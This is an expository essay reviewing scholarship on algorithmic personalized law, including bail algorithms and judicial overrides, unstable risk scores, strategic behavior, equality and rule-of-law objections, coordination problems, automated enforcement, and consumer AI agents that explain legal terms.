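Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice in real cases. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges in the unnamed city rejected 12% of the recommendations to release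 low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. The better judges paid more attention to facts the algorithm did not use, such as drug problems and the ability to pay bail.

A binding command would have prevented both good and bad overrides. It would still have reduced misconduct on average, so the case for discretion depends on whether a court system can identify its better judges or give the algorithm the facts those judges use.

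Advice can also affect decisions without improving anyone's predictions. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct. An algorithm's advice therefore has some of the force of a command.

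A bail algorithm only has to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court if released, but an algorithm that sets a personalized speed limit has to estimate how a driver's risk would change at several speeds, some of which she may never have driven. The lack of data gets worse once the limits are in force, because drivers who obey them stop producing data about higher speeds.

### Unstable scores and missing measurements

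A model can be accurate on average and still be unreliable about a particular person. Gillis (2024), in *Unstable Personalized Law*, showed this with predictions of borrowers' credit risk. Small changes to the training data changed borrowers' risk scores, while the model's overall accuracy stayed stable. If the law based each borrower's protections on her score, retraining the model could change her rights even though nothing about her had changed.

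Two equally accurate models can disagree about many people. Suppose each gives a yes-or-no answer for 100 people and is right about 80 of them. They never disagree if they are wrong about the same 20 people, and they disagree about 40 people if none of their errors overlap. If they share k errors, they disagree about 2 × (20 − k) people. Unrelated errors would overlap for about four people, which leaves about 32 disagreements. Two versions of one model probably share many more errors than that, but we can't tell how many from the 80% accuracy figure.

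Lawmakers could retrain the model less often or average several models, but either would make the law adapt more slowly, and Casey and Niblett claim fast adaptation as one of its advantages. Ben-Shahar's cruder categories would also help most people, since a small change in their score would leave them in the same group, though the few near a boundary would face a larger jump.

*The Problem of Measurability in Personalized Law* (Leibovitch 2024) examines the difficulty that some relevant facts are missing from the data altogether. In the house buyer example, the default right to the property itself depends on how attached the buyer is to the house, which a court cannot observe directly. An algorithm would have to use a substitute, such as how long she searched or how much she offered, and would then optimize for that instead. Bail has a milder form of the same problem, because missed court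 dates are easy to record but a judge may care more about violence. Kleinberg and colleagues checked the effect on violence and found that detaining people by their predicted risk of missing court also reduced violent crime. Few areas of law have records good enough for such a check.

### When people change to get a better rule

Even an accurate measurement can lose its value once people know that their rights depend on it. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021), in *To Thine Own Self Be True?*, distinguish three responses. People may misreport facts, as when a patient hides a family illness to improve her chance of a kidney transplant. They may send false signals, such as taking up hiking to get the better artificial joints given to active patients. Or they may change the characteristic being measured, which economists call moral hazard.

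Their example of a pollution law shows how moral hazard can make personalization worse than a uniform rule. One factory design costs $1 million to build and $300,000 to clean up. Another costs $1.1 million to build and $900,000 to clean up. Either cleanup is worth $500,000 to the public. A law that considers existing factories one by one would require cleanup only for the first design, where the benefit exceeds the cost. A company that knows this before building will choose the second design and pay $1.1 million instead of $1.3 million. It saves $200,000, the public loses $500,000, and society as a whole is $300,000 worse off than under a rule that made every factory clean up.

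The usual replies are that deception is expensive and that people can't manipulate an algorithm they don't understand. Barry and colleagues answer that the expense will not deter everyone, and that the effort people put into deception is wasted. Doctors and other intermediaries can also alter many people's data at once quite cheaply. Companies already spend heavily on guessing how secret search algorithms rank pages, and even a weak guess is worth acting on when the reward is large. Opacity can also lead honest people to waste effort, for example by running a marathon to prove that they are as active as the algorithm already predicts.

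Strategic behavior is a more serious problem when commands are binding. Barry and colleagues point out that Porat and Strahilevitz played down strategic behavior only when discussing defaults, and expected it to be "substantially magnified" if most terms were nonnegotiable. Someone who dislikes a command and has no right to opt out can escape it only by breaking the law or by appearing to be a different kind of person.

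In *Manipulation*, another chapter of their book, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021) also discuss false signals, along with "arbitrage", in which people act through someone the law treats better. A slow driver in a hurry could ask a friend with a higher speed limit to drive, which might be desirable, but a consumer with strong protections could also buy goods for others. They consider the overall problem minor because each trait usually has only a small effect on a command. Where the effect is larger, they would use fixed traits.

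Basing a command on many weak indicators doesn't help with the factory, where the right command depends entirely on the cost of cleaning up. A limit based only on fixed traits gives a reckless driver no reason to improve, and using traits such as sex also raises the problem of discrimination.

Personalized law already exists in a milder form. Tor (2024), in *Personalized Behavioral Regulation Is Here*, describes personalized nudges as its most developed and widely used version, and as evidence of both its potential and its difficulties. A nudge works mainly through psychology, without a ban or a tax, and personalizing it means choosing the version most likely to influence a particular person. Nudges are therefore comparatively easy to test. An agency can send two versions of a reminder to randomly chosen taxpayers, see which works better for whom, and drop the other. To test speed limits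 the same way, an agency would have to randomly assign different limits to similar drivers and fine those who exceeded them.

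## Equality, coordination and the rule of law

Randomly assigned speed limits would be unfair because they would treat similar drivers differently. Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that uniform law often has the opposite fault of treating different people alike. In his 2022 summary of their book, Ben-Shahar quotes the American judge Felix Frankfurter, who said there was "no greater inequality than the equal treatment of unequals". A $100 parking fine hurts a poor driver more than a rich one. Consumer protections are open to everyone, but Ben-Shahar told UChicago News that educated and affluent buyers benefit from them disproportionately.

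Critics of personalized law also accept that the law must treat equal cases equally and unequal cases unequally, as Busch and Hellgardt write in *The Law between Singularity and Equality*. They disagree with its proponents about which differences the law may consider. Busch and Hellgardt add that one reason to ignore some differences is that facts the law leaves out can stay private. With a uniform speed limit, the state doesn't need to know how well a driver sees or how impulsive he is.

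Ben-Shahar would consider every difference relevant to the law's aim, but he agrees that the law should not treat people merely as members of a race, sex or age group. He would therefore use many factors, mostly less sensitive ones such as income, employment, personality and past behavior, and give each a small weight. Each person would then be a "pool of one" with her own rule.

Ben-Shahar gives a similar answer to the problem of data that reflect past discrimination. He says that more data points reduce the influence of any single one. This works only if the new data are less distorted than the old. Suppose a risk score is the average of ten factors, and discrimination has raised each of them by 20% for one group. The group's scores are still 20% too high, as they would be with a single factor. Such distortions can easily have a common cause. If police stop drivers from one district twice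 as often, careful drivers there may end up with more recorded offenses, higher insurance premiums and more suspended licenses.

His other suggestion, to treat people more favorably if they have faced greater hardships, deals with the distortion directly and requires lawmakers to decide how much to correct for. Casey and Niblett likewise see discrimination as a question about the algorithm's objective, since an algorithm that reduces crime but increases inequality may achieve only part of what lawmakers want. They note that the algorithm in the bail study could also have reduced racial disparities. Biased results can therefore be avoided in at least some areas, but only if someone checks for them.

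### Who would notice an unjust rule

In *The Political Economy of Personalized Law*, Alexander Stremitzer of ETH Zurich argues that uniform rules can protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect, while personalization undermines legal activism and the social enforcement of rights. If a city wanted to harass drivers from one district with a 20 km/h limit, a uniform law would slow everyone else down too, and voters would soon object. With personalized limits, the city could slow down only the drivers it disliked.

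Two drivers under a uniform speed limit can discover unequal treatment by comparing their fines, but personalized limits are meant to differ, so a difference between two drivers does not prove unfair treatment. Suppose limits vary for legitimate reasons with a standard deviation of 15 km/h, and a biased model lowers one group's limits by an average of 5 km/h. A standard statistical test would need about 140 drivers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Someone would then have to show that differences in risk did not explain it.

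On the other hand, an auditor with access to the system could examine every driver's limit at once, which is impossible with the unrecorded decisions of traffic police. Whoever had the data, rather than the people affected, would then have to detect injustice. This supports Stremitzer's point about activism, because drivers with thousands of different limits have no common rule to campaign against. Ben-Shahar also recognizes the danger, and asks whether governments could use less transparent personal commands to pursue bad policies secretly.

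Stremitzer also warns that personalized law could degenerate into a social credit system. Legislatures could reduce that risk by restricting the data each law may use so that, for example, a person's shopping habits could not affect her speed limit.

### General rules and responsible government

Endicott and Yeung make the more basic objection that, even if the algorithms worked as promised, using them throughout the legal system would mean the end of law.

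Endicott and Yeung hold that law governs through general rules. Some rules impose duties, and others give people powers, such as the power to make a will. An official who applies a rule can cite it as a reason for his decision, so the decision doesn't rest only on his own authority. Microdirectives would replace general rules with separate commands for each person and moment, based on patterns in data. Endicott and Yeung call this "technological management" and regard it as a third opposite of the rule of law, alongside dictatorship and anarchy. They argue that its unrestrained use would violate two principles.

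The principle of private agency is that the state must treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves. Endicott and Yeung apply it to Porat and Strahilevitz's proposal for inheritance. They argue that a person who makes a will has acted and is responsible for the result, whereas someone whose estate is divided by an algorithm has done nothing, even if the algorithm guesses her wishes perfectly. Similarly, an uncle would have no reason to thank his niece for a present that a machine sent on her behalf. Their extreme example is a system that registers compatible couples as married. It might predict lasting marriages better than the couples could, but the marriages would mean nothing because nobody would have made a commitment.

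This is a good argument against replacing wills, but Porat and Strahilevitz would keep them, and a personalized default leaves people with the same power to make one as a uniform default does. When someone dies without a will, the existing statute also divides the estate without any act by the owner. Endicott and Yeung add that inheritance rules may have aims other than satisfying the dead person's preferences, such as providing for children or keeping a family in its home. A legislature might reject the proposal for that reason.

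The principle of public agency is that a community must act through officials and institutions that can give reasons for their decisions and answer for them. Endicott and Yeung imagine an overworked tribunal that could pass its simpler cases to either a panel of newly qualified lawyers or a machine that predicts the tribunal's own decisions perfectly. They prefer the panel, even if it sometimes decides differently from the tribunal, because its members listen to arguments and assess them under the law, while the machine only simulates a judgment. An engineer might explain how the machine got from the inputs to the output, but this would not be a legal reason for the decision. The example assumes that nobody can appeal, and they accept that a system with appeals might be compatible with the rule of law.

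Endicott and Yeung's objection is most damaging to Casey and Niblett's shortcut, in which a legislature that can't agree on an aim adopts predictions of what judges would decide. A legislature that publishes an aim, with a weight for each competing value, has at least made a reasoned choice that voters can judge. Endicott and Yeung would answer that this legislature still has too little responsibility for the commands that follow.

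Endicott and Yeung admit that general rules are also partly arbitrary, in the sense that the rules don't fully match the reasons behind them. The legal blood alcohol limit is the same for all drivers, although alcohol impairs some much more than others. A law against driving while dangerously impaired would fit the purpose better, but drivers would depend on each police officer's judgment. A machine that continuously assessed how a person was driving could avoid both problems, and Endicott and Yeung do not object to it. They also accept machine-run driving tests and smart traffic lights. But they reject a personalized right to vote, because a common voting age expresses the community's refusal to rank its members by maturity.

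Arbitrariness therefore can't be the only test. Endicott and Yeung say that people and officials must act for themselves "in certain crucial respects", and that it may be impossible to list them all. Such a list would clearly include marriage and voting and exclude traffic lights. Ben-Shahar and Porat's main examples include personalized speed limits and consumer rights, which are harder to classify.

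Endicott, in *Law is Impersonal*, draws a clearer line between radical personalization, which abolishes general rules, and adding general rules that make finer distinctions. Ben-Shahar and Porat's book begins with a driver who gets a parking fine of $97, when a friend with a lower income paid $39. Endicott would welcome such fines if they could be administered well, but he points out that a basic fine multiplied by 2.5 for people with high incomes is a general rule. So is the British income tax, with its rates, allowances and reliefs. Under a radically personalized tax, an algorithm would use each person's spending to estimate what she could afford and bill her that amount. The estimate might reflect her means better than her income does, but she would get no rationale for the bill that she could understand.

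On this view, a person's ability to follow the steps from a public rule to her own bill or speed limit matters much more than the number of different outcomes, since income tax already gives people a great many different bills. A driver could follow a published table that took 5 km/h off her limit for each recent crash, but she couldn't follow a limit based on an opaque estimate of her risk, even if the formula that used the estimate were public. Many of Ben-Shahar and Porat's proposals could be written as such tables, with some loss of precision, but microdirectives that depend on thousands of interacting factors could not.

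### Coordination and shared protection

Some laws work only because they are the same for everyone. Endicott quotes Ben-Shahar and Porat's own statement that it would be "a disaster" to let some people drive on the left where others drive on the right. Hellgardt argues that personalized speed limits would also make motorways more dangerous. Drivers could not anticipate one another, and nobody would know whether another driver was breaking the law. If driver A travels at a personal limit of 120 km/h and driver B, ahead, at a limit of 95, A closes a 100-meter gap in about 14 seconds, whereas the gap would stay the same if both drove at a common limit.

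Ben-Shahar and Porat devote a chapter of their book to coordination, covering group activity, individual acts, information and participation. They accept, in a passage that Endicott quotes, that personalizing rights could erode the foundations of those rights where democracy depends on equal participation.

Their 2016 article gives a more detailed answer for accidents. A pedestrian usually can't see which standard of care an approaching driver must meet, so he has to be equally careful with all of them. Standards based on risk make it easier to choose one level of caution, because they narrow the gap between safe and risky drivers. In the article's example, with equal numbers of each, they also reduce the average chance of harm from 10% to 7%. Standards based on skill widen the gap, and pedestrians may have to treat every driver as a bad one.

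In that case, Ben-Shahar and Porat would personalize less. Suppose the best standards would let some drivers impose a 30% risk and others a 50% risk if pedestrians' behavior were ignored. Lawmakers who took that behavior into account might choose 35% and 40% instead. If the harm from confusion outweighed the benefit of precision, they would keep the uniform standard.

This answer treats coordination problems as one more disadvantage to include in the calculation, which is right in principle. But the example assumes that a driver's risk depends only on her own traits and care, whereas on Hellgardt's motorway some of the danger comes from differences between drivers' speeds. Many countries already have lower limits for trucks, but other drivers can see that a vehicle is a truck. Cars could display their drivers' personal limits, but this might cause another problem that Hellgardt describes,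 in which people feel publicly degraded, like a 25-year-old who is still not allowed to buy alcohol.

Giving people different commands might improve coordination if one system plans the commands together. Endicott and Yeung observe that a smart traffic system can reduce jams by sending vehicles along different routes. However, it would not control pedestrians and cyclists.

Hellgardt's other concern is consumer law. A uniform definition of "consumer" puts experienced and vulnerable buyers in one group, whose combined market power gets everyone average terms and prices. If the experienced buyers leave the group in return for better terms, the vulnerable ones must pay more or accept weaker rights. Hellgardt calls this redistribution from the bottom up. The state could compensate the vulnerable buyers through taxes and welfare, but people who used to be ordinary customers would then depend on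 charity.

In his 2019 talk, Porat thought that ending this kind of subsidy, in which careful shoppers pay for careless ones, might be more just. The two scholars disagree partly because they have different people in mind. A customer may be expensive to protect because she is careless or because she doesn't understand what she is buying, and a seller's records of returned goods may look the same in both cases. A law could give vulnerable buyers stronger rights and forbid sellers to charge them more. But sellers would then have a reason to turn these buyers away, which the law would also have to prevent.

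### Opaque commands and automatic enforcement

The objections so far would apply even if the police enforced microdirectives no more strictly than ordinary law. Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, expect enforcement to become automatic too. They imagine a system that issues commands about how people cross the street and what they may say online, detects disobedience, and supplies the evidence for a prosecution, even though nobody can explain how it generates those commands.

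Parts of this system already exist. Speed cameras send a fine to the car's owner, who is presumed guilty unless he names another driver. American courts have found serious flaws in breathalyzers, but defendants have struggled to get access to the devices and their software, sometimes litigating for years. Penney and Schneier's example of a present-day microdirective is the copyright takedown notice, which software sends automatically when it finds apparent infringement. The example is imperfect because these notices usually come from private companies and arrive after the act, but it shows how easily software can make accusations.

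Penney and Schneier foresee two main harms. Defendants could not challenge commands they could not understand, and constant surveillance would make people afraid to speak and act freely. They cite research, some of it by Penney, that found personalized legal threats can have such a chilling effect. They would ban some surveillance technology, require systems to be explainable, and allow automated personal enforcement only where it threatens no fundamental rights, as in routine administration.

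Casey and Niblett think critics ask for the wrong kind of transparency. They argue that a human brain is even harder to inspect than an algorithm, and that a judge's written opinion may only justify a decision she made for other reasons. They would instead disclose the system's objective, how people chose that objective, programmed the system and selected its data, and how well the system performed in audits.

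These disclosures would help voters and researchers more than defendants. If an audit found that 98% of commands were correct, a driver still wouldn't know whether his was among the other 2%. At that rate, a system that issued a million commands a day would get 20,000 wrong. A judge's opinion gives an appeal court something to check, even if it is a rationalization. Trade secrets are also a problem. Casey and Niblett accept that private suppliers may have financial reasons to hide how their systems work, and they recommend that the government either supply the algorithms itself or regulate the companies that do.

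Letting officials overrule the algorithm could correct some errors, but Casey and Niblett warn that it could also bring back the bias and inconsistency the algorithm was meant to remove. People can safely correct an obvious mistake, but a command that merely looks strange may reflect a real pattern that nobody had noticed. Casey and Niblett would therefore keep human intervention to a minimum where the main purpose is to overcome human bias or to bind the government in advance. The bail evidence supports them on average, since most judges who overruled the algorithm did worse than it did.

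A right to challenge the facts would avoid much of this difficulty. A driver could show that the system had used someone else's crash record, and the court could have his limit recalculated without changing the algorithm. Neither this right nor Casey and Niblett's disclosures would reduce the chilling effect, because enforcement would still depend on surveillance. Personalization increases that dependence. An officer with a radar gun can enforce a uniform limit without knowing who is driving, but she has to identify the driver to enforce a personal one.

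### Personalized explanations and consumers' own agents

Toivonen and colleagues would keep the law uniform and personalize its explanation. They report that typical legal documents require at least the third of five levels of reading skill, which most adults do not reach. An AI assistant could explain a loan agreement in plain language and show what it means for a particular borrower's finances. Toivonen and colleagues also want the law to give people more ways to tailor their own legal position, as wills and contracts already do.

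This avoids most of the objections. Everyone keeps the same rights, so two borrowers can still compare their treatment, and drivers still know what speed limit applies to others. It also preserves private agency. Endicott and Yeung do not object to software that drafts a will for someone to sign, change or ignore. The remaining risk is a wrong explanation. Toivonen and colleagues warn that AI systems can invent information or miss default rules that don't appear in the text of a contract. A court would still apply the real law, but by then a misinformed borrower might already have missed the deadline for cancelling the loan.

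In *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*, Busch makes a similar proposal for the information that sellers must give consumers. Under Porat's proposal, a seller or regulator would use a profile of the buyer to select the warnings she sees. Busch would have the buyer's own AI agent select them. The law could then require sellers to disclose more than they do now, in machine-readable form, because information overload isn't a problem for an agent. European law is already moving in this direction. Digital product passports, which record a product's materials, manufacture and repair options, will become mandatory for various kinds of goods between 2026 and 2030.

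All buyers would be entitled to the same information, so the arrangement would preserve equal rights and the shared protection that Hellgardt values. The state would not need to profile anyone, and the seller would not need a profile to choose the warnings. The agent would still need a lot of information about its user, and Busch acknowledges that some consumers would have better agents than others and that many could not judge how well theirs worked. He therefore opposes relaxing disclosure duties for buyers who use agents, which would leave a person with a poor agent less protected than she is today.
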